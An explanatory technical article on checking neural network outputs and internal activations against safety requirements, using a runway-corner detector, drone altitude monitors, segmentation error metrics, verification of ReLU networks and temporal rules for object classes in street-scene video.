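# Checking High-Dimensional Outputs and Internal Data of Neural Networks Against Requirements

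## Scalar outputs, structured outputs and hidden activations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on example data. Engineers use neural networks to find runways in camera images, steer cars and robots, and write text. Where a mistake could hurt someone, they have to show that the network, or the system around it, meets its requirements. A requirement states what a system or component must do, precisely enough that evidence can show whether it does. If the output is a single number, such as a speed or an altitude, engineers can check it mostly by comparing it with a limit. But many networks produce large collections of related numbers, and compute far larger collections of intermediate numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. It is often unclear what to compare these numbers with.

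### From pixels to eight numbers

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network as a graph of simple operations. A very small one takes a number $x$, computes $2x+1$, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative:

$$f(x)=\max(0,\;2x+1)$$

Training adjusts the multiplying and adding. The cut at zero is an activation function, and without such functions a network of any size would be equivalent to a single sum of multiples of its inputs. Practical networks arrange their operations in layers, each feeding the next. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. The number that a neuron (one node of the graph) in a hidden layer produces for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a layer form a vector.

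In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last stage produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax usually turns the $n$ logits $x_1,\dots,x_n$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp(x_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(x_k)}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It does not ensure that a class with a score of 0.67 is correct two times in three, although people read the scores as probabilities. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, notes that the networks tend to overestimate their confidence, especially on data unlike their training data.

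A class label is a simple output, while a structured output has many related elements, as in a set of detected objects, a planned trajectory or a text. Semantic segmentation also produces a structured output, a mask that assigns a class such as road or person to every pixel of an image. Even for a small image of 224 by 224 pixels, the mask holds 50,176 labels.

The runway detector that Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built for *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* has a much smaller output, which shows how small an output can be compared with the data a network processes to produce it. The detector locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image. A separate calculation then compares the corners with the runway's known geometry to work out the position of the camera, and therefore of the aircraft. One image passes through the system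 as follows.

The image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The network divides it into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels square. Its hidden layers mix information between patches and end with a vector $z_p$ of 384 activations for every patch $p$. That makes 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers in this one layer. For each corner $k$ the network then multiplies every patch vector by a set of 384 weights, $w_k$, which gives one logit per patch and corner. Softmax across the 256 patches turns the logits for a corner into shares $\alpha_{pk}$, and the estimated corner is the average of the patch centres $c_p$, weighted by those shares:

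$$(\hat u_k,\hat v_k)=\sum_{p=1}^{256}\alpha_{pk}\,c_p$$

Four corners with two coordinates each make eight output numbers.

Those eight numbers are positions in the image that anyone can convert to pixels, and the effect of an error in them is known. According to Valentin and colleagues, being more than two pixels off can shift the computed position of the aircraft by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach. Activation 212 of patch 90 has no such known meaning or error effect. Training gave it whatever role helped to reduce the error on the examples.

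Because the formula averages patch centres, its result always lies inside the image. The detector therefore returns four plausible-looking corners for any input, even a photograph with no runway or one with some corners out of view, and a check that each coordinate falls within the image can never fail. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026), on runway perception for landing aircraft, points out that on final approach the edge of the frame can cut corners off, or something can hide them, and that position calculations based on corners alone may then fail.

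### A complete scalar check

Compare this with a drone that must stay between the ground and 400 feet, and whose vertical speed must stay between −200 and 150 feet per minute. The vertical speeds come from Schumann, Rozier and colleagues (2015), who wrote such checks for NASA's experimental Swift drone in *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*; they offer the figures as illustrations, which need not match the aircraft's real limits. If $h_t$ is the altitude in feet at second $t$, the whole requirement is

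$$0\le h_t\le 400\qquad\text{and}\qquad -200\le 60\,(h_t-h_{t-1})\le 150,$$

where the factor 60 converts feet per second to feet per minute. Four readings are enough to see it work.

| Second | Altitude (ft) | Vertical speed (ft/min) | Altitude in range? | Speed in range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 395 | – | yes | – |
| 1 | 397 | 120 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 400 | 180 | yes | no |
| 3 | 401 | 60 | no | yes |

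Real altimeters are noisy, so Schumann and colleagues smooth the differences before comparing them with a limit. They also write rules with deadlines, such as reaching 600 feet within five minutes of take-off, which require little more than adding a clock to the check.

This is so easy partly because altitude has a unit, and 400 feet means the same to the engineer, the pilot and the regulator. The limit also comes from outside the software, from a flight rule, the strength of the airframe or a hazard analysis, which is a study of what could go wrong and how bad it would be. And a violation has a known meaning, so whoever receives the alarm knows roughly what to do next. In the Swift rules, drawing more than 50 amperes for over 30 seconds risks overheating the battery, while an airspeed below stall speed in flight points to a broken airspeed sensor, a dangerous manoeuvre or a dead engine.

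### What it means to meet a requirement

A requirement that is easy to check can still be wrong. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), which describes monitors for the German Aerospace Center's drones, attributes many system failures to the difficulty of writing requirements that are correct, complete and free of contradictions. In these failures, the software met its specification, but an assumption about its surroundings stopped being true.

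Safety engineers therefore separate verification from validation. Houben and colleagues take the distinction from the functional safety standard for cars. Verification determines whether a system meets its stated requirements, by test, analysis or proof, and validation determines whether those requirements are enough to make it safe. Flight logs can verify that the drone stayed below 400 feet, but noticing a 380-foot crane on the route is part of validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook makes nearly the same distinction, except that validation checks the system against the customer's expectations. Machine-learning researchers use "validation" to mean measuring performance on data set aside from training, which a safety engineer would count as part of verification.

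The results become evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a landing system, the main claim might be that it will not guide an aircraft to the wrong place. Supporting claims would cover the training data, the detector's accuracy, the alarms and the pilot's response to them. The argument can have a gap even when every piece of evidence is sound, for instance if nobody has shown that the pilot has time to react.

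A system's stated use includes its operational design domain, the set of conditions under which its designers intend it to work. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the term to the machine-learning component and wants the domain to cover the range and distribution of each operating parameter and the dependencies between parameters. One of EASA's case studies is Daedalean's visual landing system, which is intended for hard-surface runways in daylight and in weather clear enough to fly by sight. An input can be inside the domain and still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs drawn from the distribution of the training data. A snowy runway is an example if the domain allows winter operations but the training images contain no snow.

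### Tests, proofs and monitors

**A test** runs the system on chosen samples and compares the results with known answers. Valentin and colleagues ran their detector on 47,472 test images. The median error was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because the detector made large errors on a minority of images in which the runway was hidden or partly missing. These results are direct evidence about the tested images, and they are also evidence about new images from the same distribution. If $n$ independent samples produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If all 47,472 images had passed, this bound would be roughly 1 in 16,000 per image.

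Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this by statistics alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, which is impractical. The aviation software standard DO-178C therefore treats testing as only one part of verification, since tests cannot show that errors are absent.

A proof covers every input in a set, even if the set is infinite. For example, if the network is $f(x)=\max(0,2x+1)$ and $x$ can be any number from −1 to 1, then $2x+1$ lies between −1 and 3, so the output lies between 0 and 3. The interval from 0 to 3 is the reachable set, the set of all outputs that the network can produce from those inputs.

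For bigger networks, this kind of calculation overestimates the range of possible outputs. Suppose two neurons both carry the value $x$ and the next one subtracts them. The true result is always zero, but a method that tracks only intervals treats the two values as unrelated and gives a range of −2 to 2. Because the computed range always contains the true one, such a method will not prove something false, though it may fail to prove something true.

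The harder limitation is that someone has to define both the set of inputs and the property mathematically. Albarghouthi thinks that this rules out a proof of full correctness for tasks like recognising cats, because nobody can define the task. Partial properties can still be defined, and the best studied is robustness, which requires that a small change to an image not change the network's answer. The set of inputs is also hard to define. Houben and colleagues observe that a safety property need only hold for real images, which are a tiny and unknown part of all possible arrays of pixels, and they consider checks near known images more practical than a proof over all inputs. A proof for the neighbourhood of a known image is strong evidence about that image and its near-copies, but it provides no evidence about an airport that is not in the collection.

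A **monitor** is a component that checks a network's inputs, activations or outputs during operation and raises an alarm. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors for aircraft from the German manufacturer Volocopter. Its three-line introductory example reads the altitude, computes the average over the past 60 seconds once per second, and alerts the operator if that average exceeds 300. The team ran the monitors on recorded logs, in simulation and on the aircraft's hardware, and ran some in test flights, without changing the rules in between. The same rule can therefore serve as the pass criterion of a test and as a monitor.

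A monitor deals with the input that has actually arrived, which no test or proof is guaranteed to have covered, but it establishes nothing in advance. It can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and an alarm helps only if a safe alternative exists and there is time to switch to it. The monitor is also safety-critical software, and Baumeister and colleagues evaluated theirs in the same stages as the components it watches.

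### Why look inside at all

Some things are hard or impossible to tell from a network's outputs, which is a reason to check the 98,304 activations too. Otherwise it would be reasonable to leave the activations out, because all three kinds of check work on outputs alone and outputs are what affect the world.

A network can produce a correct output for the wrong reason. The training and test images for the runway detector come from the same four sources, a flight simulator and three providers of satellite or aerial views, each with its own colours and textures. A network that relied on these colours and textures could do well in both training and testing, then fail on images from a real camera. Valentin and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell such a network from one that relies on runway edges and markings by test results alone, so they examine the network's activations. Researchers also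 build test sets in which the misleading cue is absent or reversed. That is probably simpler when someone already suspects a particular cue, but examining activations is more useful for cues that nobody thought of.

Activations may also reveal an error before it reaches the output, or when the output does not show it. For example, the detector always returns four corners, so it can give a numerically confident answer for an ordinary-looking image even when the activations lack the runway features on which correct answers normally depend. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies the same idea to networks that control robots, looking for signs of failure in their activations. It also shows that the choice of layer matters. In one of the robot models, a simple classifier trained on the main network's activations recovered only 7 of 21 concepts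 (properties that people can name), so the researchers took their data from the part that generates the movements.

Finally, some requirements concern things that the network never outputs. For example, it is sensible to require that the estimated corners depend on the runway's edges and markings and not on haze, and EASA's guidance has begun to move in this direction, but the eight output coordinates contain no information about haze. Houben and colleagues say that verifying most desirable properties requires knowledge of a network's inner workings, which is often available only by interpreting its intermediate data or building a simpler stand-in model. They add that a stand-in is not guaranteed to be faithful to the original. Interpretations also need supporting evidence, because a check that finds "runway edge" in the activations is only as reliable as the evidence that those activations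 represent a runway edge.

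## Why high-dimensional data are harder to check

"High-dimensional" loosely describes several difficulties, not all of which come from size. The most basic is that, even for a tiny image, someone has to define "pedestrian" in terms a program can apply to pixels before anyone can check a mask for missing pedestrians.

### Words defined by other words

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to write such a definition. An object in the image $I$ is a pedestrian if it is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected. In logical notation, slightly shortened, the part about the body is

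$$\exists\, l,l',t,a,a',h\in I:\;\text{Leg}(l)\wedge\text{Leg}(l')\wedge\text{Torso}(t)\wedge\text{Arm}(a)\wedge\text{Arm}(a')\wedge\text{Head}(h)\wedge\text{Connected}(l,l',t,a,a').$$

This formula is harder to check than the drone's altitude rule, although it looks as precise. An altimeter measures altitude, but no instrument measures whether Leg($l$) is true. Deciding which pixels form a leg is about as hard as deciding which form a pedestrian, and splitting "leg" into "thigh" and "foot" leaves the same difficulty. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The formula defines a concept that nobody can specify in terms of pixels by using four others that have the same problem.

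The definition is also incomplete, because someone in a wheelchair whose head is behind a lamp post does not satisfy it. A large set of labelled examples cannot replace a specification either, because a specification must apply to every possible input, not only those in a training set.

Engineers can sometimes write a requirement without the word "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki consider "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely specifiable, because radar or a laser scanner can establish that something is there, whereas "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" is not. The obstacle rule is enough if the car only has to avoid people, but not if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to tell which of two obstacles is a person. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (2020), Serrano, Sylla and Warren likewise think it impossible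 to specify correct pedestrian classification formally. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still gives missing specifications as the reason why safety analysis of such systems is hard, and points out that unit tests and modular design depend on specifications too.

Activations are even harder to check. People can label examples of legs because they agree on most legs when they see them, but nobody can point to an example of what activation 212 of the runway detector should respond to. For large transformer models, including their detector, Valentin and colleagues assume that a property corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of changes across many activations. They reject the idea that each of the 384 activations in a patch tracks one nameable thing, such as blue sky.

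A limit on a single activation can fail when each property of the input affects several activations. Suppose a network has two activations, and blue sky adds (3, 4) to the pair while haze adds (4, −3). The first activation is then 3 with sky alone, 4 with haze alone and 7 with both. An upper limit of 5 on it would accept either property but reject the combination, which is unlikely to be what anyone wanted. Someone who knew the two directions could detect sky by computing $(3a_1+4a_2)/25$, which is 1 when sky is present and 0 when only haze is, but a network doesn't come with a list of its directions.

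Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much these gaps matter for ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. They weighted each method in the standard by how strongly it is recommended, and counted "verification" (mainly reviews and analysis) separately from testing. Without a specification, only about half of each group remains usable, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable network, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, compared with only 26% of the verification methods. A pedestrian detector built from a neural network has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation.

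### What an average hides

For a test set, people can make up for the missing definition by labelling the images by hand. The obvious check is then to count the pixels where the network and the labels agree.

Take a mask of 720 by 960 pixels, or 691,200 labels. This is the size of the street scenes from the CamVid collection that Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) used in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. Suppose the network gets everything right except that it leaves out one person, who is 20 pixels wide and 50 tall. Its accuracy is

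$$1-\frac{1{,}000}{691{,}200}=99.86\%.$$

A second network that detects the person but mislabels 1,500 pixels along the kerbs scores 99.78%, which makes it the worse network by this measure.

Researchers more often report the mean intersection over union. For each class, they divide the number of pixels that both the network and the labels assign to it by the number that either assigns to it, then average the results over the classes. If the missing person was the only one in the image, the "person" class scores zero and the mean over 12 classes falls to about 0.92, which makes the error easier to notice. But if the image also contains a group of people close to the camera who cover 49,000 pixels, all labelled correctly, the "person" class scores 0.98 and the mean is 0.998, which again hides the missing person. *IDD-AW* (2023), a benchmark for driving in bad weather, reports the same problem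 with this score and proposes a version that adds penalties for mistakes on classes such as pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs.

Weighting the classes still doesn't account for where the errors are. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, start from the physical size of a pixel. If a camera image is 1,080 pixels high and covers 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres, one pixel corresponds to 0.93 centimetres, so a single wrong pixel hardly matters. Errors along an object's outline also hardly matter, as long as the path-planning software keeps a sufficient buffer, but a solid block of wrong pixels in the planned path does matter.

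Their check therefore ignores errors outside a critical region and errors along outlines. It then slides a square window over the image and reports "unsafe" wherever the share of wrong pixels in the window exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a 5 by 5 window with eight wrong pixels (0.32) fails. An image with many errors along outlines can thus pass, even though one with far fewer errors fails because they form a block in the car's path.

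Passing this rule with small windows does not guarantee passing with larger ones. If a 3 by 3 square has an error in each corner, every 2 by 2 window contains one error in four pixels, or 0.25, which passes a threshold of 0.4. The whole square contains four in nine, or 0.44, and fails. Cheng and colleagues therefore had to design a procedure that rules out the larger sizes without trying them all. The averages were easy to compute because they did not require choosing a window size, a threshold or a critical region. With this rule, someone has to justify all three choices, which depend on the planner and the car.

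Texts have the same weakness. Dropping the word "not" from a 1,000-word set of medical instructions changes 0.1% of the words.

### Many chances to be wrong

One could give up on averages and require every pixel to be right. The trouble then is the number of opportunities for error. Let $E_i$ be the event that pixel $i$ is wrong. For two pixels,

$$P(E_1\cup E_2)=P(E_1)+P(E_2)-P(E_1\cap E_2)\le P(E_1)+P(E_2),$$

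because adding the two probabilities counts the cases in which both pixels are wrong twice. Adding the other pixels one at a time gives the union bound. If each of $N$ pixels is wrong with probability at most $p$, then

$$P(\text{at least one pixel is wrong})\le Np.$$

The bound holds regardless of how the errors are related. With a per-pixel error probability $p$ of one in a million and $N = 691{,}200$ pixels, the bound is 0.69. If the errors are independent, the exact probability is $1-(1-p)^N\approx 0.50$, so about half of all masks contain at least one error.

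By the union bound, at most one mask in a thousand will contain an error if each pixel's error probability is at most $0.001/691{,}200$, or about 1.4 in a billion. By the $3/n$ rule for tests without failures, showing this for a single pixel would take around two billion images.

A segmentation network is unlikely to produce even a short run of perfect masks, because some pixel on some outline is nearly always wrong. This makes it impractical to treat each mask as one item that is either entirely right or not, even though that would take much less testing, with about 3,000 perfect masks in a row supporting the same claim with 95% confidence. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) encountered both obstacles in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. They aimed to certify that a mask stays the same under small disturbances of the image, by running the network on many noisy copies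 and testing statistically whether each label persists. If they treated the mask as a single item, one unstable pixel spoiled the result. If they tested pixels separately, each test had a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong, and the union bound on the chance of any error in the mask was $N\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.001 this bound is 691, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never more than 1.

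The standard correction is to run each of the $N$ tests at $\alpha/N$, which Fischer and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical. The number of noisy copies needed varies widely between pixels. Suppose a test only has to show that a label appears in more than half of all noisy copies. For a pixel whose label never changes, 10 agreeing copies are enough at $\alpha=0.001$, since $2^{-10}$ is just below 0.001, and the corrected test for a million pixels needs 30. For a pixel on someone's outline whose label holds in 55% of copies, the corrected test needs thousands. Large masks contain many such pixels, and the whole mask can't be guaranteed until every one of them passes its test.

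In practice, however, errors in neighbouring pixels tend to occur together, for example when the network misses a whole person. The next table varies only how the errors are correlated. Each pixel still has an error probability of one in a million, so masks still contain 0.69 wrong pixels on average.

| Relation between errors | Masks with an error | Wrong pixels in such a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same mask | 69% | 1 |
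| Independent | 50% | usually 1 or 2 |
| Blocks of 1,000 fail together | 0.07% | usually 1,000 |
| All pixels fail together | 0.0001% | 691,200 |

When pixel errors are correlated, perfect masks are far more common, but the remaining errors are far more dangerous. A network with the third pattern leaves out a person-sized block about once in 1,400 images, while a network with the second pattern produces specks too small for a driver to notice in every other image. Someone who sees only the per-pixel error rate cannot tell the two networks apart.

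Unless correlation has been established, a guarantee has to use the top row. Hashemi and colleagues say this weakening is why probabilistic verification methods have mostly been used for classification, where each image has one answer. Conformal inference can avoid the sum over pixels by bounding the largest error in the whole output.

### Boxes, balls and distances

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a vector of activations is normal, that is, similar to those the network produced on its training images. The simplest monitor records the lowest and highest value of each activation during training and raises an alarm if a new value falls outside that range. Together, these limits form a box with one dimension per activation. Each limit is sensible on its own, but the box allows every combination of permitted values, including those in which all the activations are near their extremes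 at once.

To see how much that adds, assume that the normal vectors fill a ball, so that a large value in one activation leaves less room for the others. The smallest box around a ball of radius $r$ has sides of $2r$. In an even number of dimensions $d$, the ball fills this share of the box:

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,(d/2)!}$$

The largest ball that fits inside a cube fills a smaller share of the cube's volume as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. The share is 79% for a circle in a square, 0.25% in 10 dimensions and about one part in 40 million in 20 dimensions. For the 384 activations of one runway patch, it is less than one part in $10^{376}$. The rest of the volume lies towards the corners, which are $\sqrt d$ times as far from the centre as the faces are, or 1.4 times as far in two dimensions and almost 20 times in 384.

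When limits are set on each activation separately, almost all the combinations they allow never occurred in training. Box-shaped sets of possible outputs have the same problem, and Hashemi and colleagues describe them as a significant source of excess caution in high dimensions. A CamVid mask comes from 12 logits per pixel, so its box has about 8.3 million dimensions. As with the intervals computed for small networks, the empty space inside these limits cannot make a proof wrong, but in a monitor it lets abnormal inputs through.

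The obvious alternative is to measure the distance from a new vector to the nearest training vector and raise an alarm if it is large. Here the difficulty is that in many dimensions, distances between random points become nearly equal. The squared distance between two points $x$ and $y$ is a sum of $d$ terms,

$$D^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-y_i)^2 .$$

The squared distance between two points is the sum of $d$ squared coordinate differences. If these terms are independent and similarly distributed, the average of the sum grows in proportion to $d$, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt d$, because high and low terms partly cancel. For example, if the coordinates are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the typical distance in 384 dimensions is 8, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. In 98,304 dimensions, the number of activations in one layer of a runway detector, the typical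 distance is 128 and the standard deviation is still about 0.24. The standard deviation has therefore fallen from 3% of the typical distance to 0.2%.

*Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) derives the same rate, $1/\sqrt d$, for the shrinking gap between the distances to the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of points, relative to the nearest distance. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) attributes poorer results in systems that look up documents by vector similarity to this loss of contrast. The loss also leaves a narrow margin for setting a monitor's alarm threshold.

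Distances can still be useful in high dimensions, depending on how much of the data in the added dimensions is informative. In the 384-dimensional example, a distance of 6 is only a quarter below the typical value, but it is about eight standard deviations away and would hardly ever arise by chance. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) examines points that belong together but carry noise. If the real differences between unrelated points grow quickly enough relative to the noise as dimensions are added, the nearest neighbour is very likely the right one, even as the relative contrast falls to zero.

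The calculation also assumed independent coordinates, which images and activations do not have. According to the manifold hypothesis, much real data lies on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a camera approaching one runway in constant light and weather can change its position in three ways and its orientation in three more, so its images vary in only six ways, although each contains 150,528 numbers. Having fewer dimensions helps keep the distances between points from becoming nearly equal. Points spread evenly through a three-dimensional cube have distances with a relative spread of 38%, and placing that cube inside a 384-dimensional space does not change those distances. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) suggests that this is why nearest-neighbour classifiers still work reasonably well on high-dimensional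 data.

A thin surface takes up even less of the box than a ball does, so more of the box is empty. But if the inputs that arrive in operation also lie near the surface, they rarely end up in the empty corners. An engineer who could find the few directions in which the surface extends could also set limits along those directions, and a box would fit much better there.

A safety argument should not include a precise figure for the number of dimensions, though. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that the hypothesis remains disputed and show that the usual estimates for hidden layers are unreliable. The common types of layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so they can fold or flatten a sheet but cannot turn it into a solid. The true dimension therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet almost all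 published studies report estimates that rise through the early layers, and Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise in three language models. They conclude that the estimates cannot be used even to tell which of two layers has the higher dimension.

### Patterns of neurons switched on and off

A proof could, in principle, replace this sampling and measuring by covering every input in a set, but the obstacle is the amount of computation. Many networks use the function $\max(0,x)$ from the earlier example, known as ReLU. A ReLU neuron is either on, and passes its input through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network reduces to multiplications and additions, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern of on and off neurons violates the property.

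With $n$ neurons there can be up to $2^n$ patterns. Ten neurons allow 1,024, and 300 allow about $2\times10^{90}$, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Image networks in practical use can have tens of thousands of neurons, as Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every case. Tests and monitors avoid this difficulty because running the network on one input involves only one pattern.

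The number $2^n$ is only an upper limit, and many of the patterns may be impossible. If a single number feeds a layer of $n$ neurons, each neuron switches at no more than one value of that number, so at most $n+1$ patterns can occur. Three neurons then have at most four patterns rather than eight. Far more patterns are possible when the input is an image that can vary in thousands of independent ways.

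Verification programs also avoid checking the patterns one by one. Duong and colleagues illustrate their program, VeriStable, on a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. The goal is to prove that the first output is always larger than the second. The hidden neurons could form 16 on/off patterns. VeriStable first computes a range for each neuron over all permitted inputs. The ranges show that one neuron never receives a negative input, so it is always on and eight patterns remain. The program then splits the problem according to whether another neuron is on or off. In the "off" half, the computed ranges already prove the property, so four more patterns need no individual checks. On harder benchmarks, such steps together with parallel search and restarts let VeriStable solve 12 times as many problems as its predecessor.

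Serrano and colleagues reduced the number of input dimensions that the verifier had to cover. Their network estimates a car's distance to a lane marking from a 16-by-16-pixel image. They trained a second network to generate such an image from the car's distance and angle, and joined the two networks. The verifier then had to cover a range of distances and angles instead of a region of 256-dimensional image space, where such tools scale worse. For each of 400 cells in this range, the verifier could prove that the error stays below the permitted limit, find a distance and angle at which it does not, or reach no decision. The proofs cover only images that the second network generates, so someone still has to show that real images resemble them closely enough.

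### No correct answer to compare with

Several of these checks assume that someone knows the right output. A person can supply a label such as "cat" at a glance, but one CamVid mask requires 691,200 labels. People can outline whole objects and fill them in, but tracing every outline still takes a lot of work.

The labels are also uncertain along the outlines of objects. Cheng and colleagues note that the boundary between a pedestrian and the background is hard to justify pixel by pixel. If the missing person of 20 by 50 pixels is a plain rectangle, 136 of the 1,000 pixels lie on its edge, so two careful annotators could disagree about roughly a seventh of the person. For long texts there may be no single right answer, since two good summaries of the same report can have few sentences in common.

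Labels are expensive to produce, and once the network is in operation, they are not available at all. A car, for example, relies on the network to produce a mask of the road ahead because it has no correct mask, so it cannot check the network's output against one.

Hidden activations have no correct values that labelling could supply. Exchanging two neurons in the same hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two entries in the activation vector but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A plain layer of 384 neurons therefore has $384!$ equally correct arrangements. Training the network again from a different random start changes much more than the order. An engineer can therefore check whether an activation is usual for this network, or whether it helps to predict something that people can label, but not whether a value such as 0.7 is correct.

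### Long but easy to check

Size alone does not cause these difficulties. A list of a million numbers is also high-dimensional data, but checking that it is in ascending order takes only 999,999 comparisons of neighbours. The best example of large data that can be checked is a formal proof, in which every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. Even if a proof has 691,200 lines, as many as the mask has pixels, and no person ever reads all of it, a small program called a proof checker can go through it line by line and accept or reject it.

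This is easy because the rules settle every line without relying on anything outside the proof, so nobody has to recognise anything comparable to a "leg". The checker uses no reference proof and takes no average, so it rejects the proof if even one of the 691,200 lines is bad. Applying a rule to a line gives a definite answer, so small probabilities of error don't add up across lines.

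## Checking an output without the correct answer

A program can completely check a sorted list or a formal proof because the rules fully define what is correct. Nobody can write such complete rules for a segmentation mask or a set of detected objects, but engineers can often write conditions that every correct output should meet, such as that two cars cannot occupy the same space. An output that breaks a correctly stated condition is wrong, even if the right answer is unknown, but an output that meets it may also be wrong. The value of these partial checks therefore depends on how many wrong outputs pass and how many correct outputs fail because a condition is too strict.

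### Rules within one output

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives such a list for six consecutive frames from KITTI, a public collection of street scenes filmed from a moving car. In the first frame, the detector returns a cyclist box spanning pixels 479 to 690 horizontally and 124 to 382 vertically, and a pedestrian box spanning pixels 522 to 632 horizontally and 130 to 377 vertically.

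Suppose the rule allows at most 80% of a pedestrian's box to lie inside a cyclist's box. All 110 × 247 = 27,170 pixels of the pedestrian's box are inside the cyclist's box, so the overlap is 100% and the rule triggers an alarm. The detector has probably counted the rider twice. But a pedestrian standing in front of a cyclist could produce the same two boxes, in which case both would be correct and the alarm would be false.

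*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes several rules of this sort, none longer than 60 lines of code. Its overlap rule raises an alarm only if three vehicle boxes overlap heavily. This avoids false alarms when one car is parked behind another, but it misses a car that the detector has counted only twice. Another rule compares the objects found by a laser scanner with those found by a camera, since at least one must be wrong if they disagree.

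Kang and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen alarms from each rule. All 50 from the overlap rule pointed to real mistakes, as did 49 of the 50 from the sensor comparison. These figures don't measure how many mistakes the rules missed. The rules can, however, catch mistakes that a check for low confidence would miss, since some of the mistakes in the video test had higher confidence scores than about 94% of all boxes.

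Limits on size and position can also come from data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, describes a monitor that learns how large boxes usually are in each part of the image. This saves engineers from setting the limits by hand, but anything rare, such as a worker on a tall ladder, can cause a false alarm.

The runway detector's four corners allow a similar check. On a normal approach, perspective makes the near end of the runway wider in the image than the far end, so an output with a wider far end is wrong. However, a rule about an output's shape cannot reveal an error that shifts all its parts equally. For example, if the detector places all four corners 20 pixels too far to the left, both widths stay the same and the outline is still plausible, but the computed position of the aircraft is far off.

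### Rules over time

A check on video can also compare an output with the outputs for earlier frames. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, several sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing her class and so could not predict her path. Before the crash, the software would have repeatedly broken a rule that objects must keep their class, and this rule can be checked without knowing which class is right.

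Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed a notation for such rules, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. It combines a temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually", with operations on regions of space, such as the overlap of two boxes. The core of the rule about classes is

$$\square\,\forall Id_1@x.\;\square\,\forall Id_2.\;\bigl((\mathcal F-x\ge 1\,\wedge\, Id_2=Id_1)\Rightarrow C(Id_2)=C(Id_1)\bigr).$$

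The square means "in this frame and every later one", and $\forall Id_1$ means "for every object in the frame". $@x$ stores the number of the frame in which the object was picked, so the rest of the formula can use it. $\mathcal F$ is the number of the frame being examined, and $C$ is an object's class. The whole formula means that if an object with the same ID appears in a later frame, it must have the same class as before.

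The KITTI list contains the following entries for object 2.

| Frame | Class | Left and right edge (pixels) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 479–690 | 211 |
| 1 | cyclist | 493–699 | 206 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 511–724 | 213 |
| 3 | cyclist | 493–705 | 212 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 551–658 | 107 |
| 5 | cyclist | 506–695 | 189 |

To evaluate the formula, the program picks an object and a frame, here object 2 in frame 0, and works backwards from the last frame. In frame 5 the class is "cyclist", as in frame 0, so the condition holds from there on. In frame 4 the class is "pedestrian", so the condition does not hold from frame 4 on, or from any earlier frame. A single failed combination makes the whole formula false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a looser version in which the class only has to be right in four out of five frames. Object 2 fails that too, because no five consecutive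 frames contain more than three "cyclist" labels.

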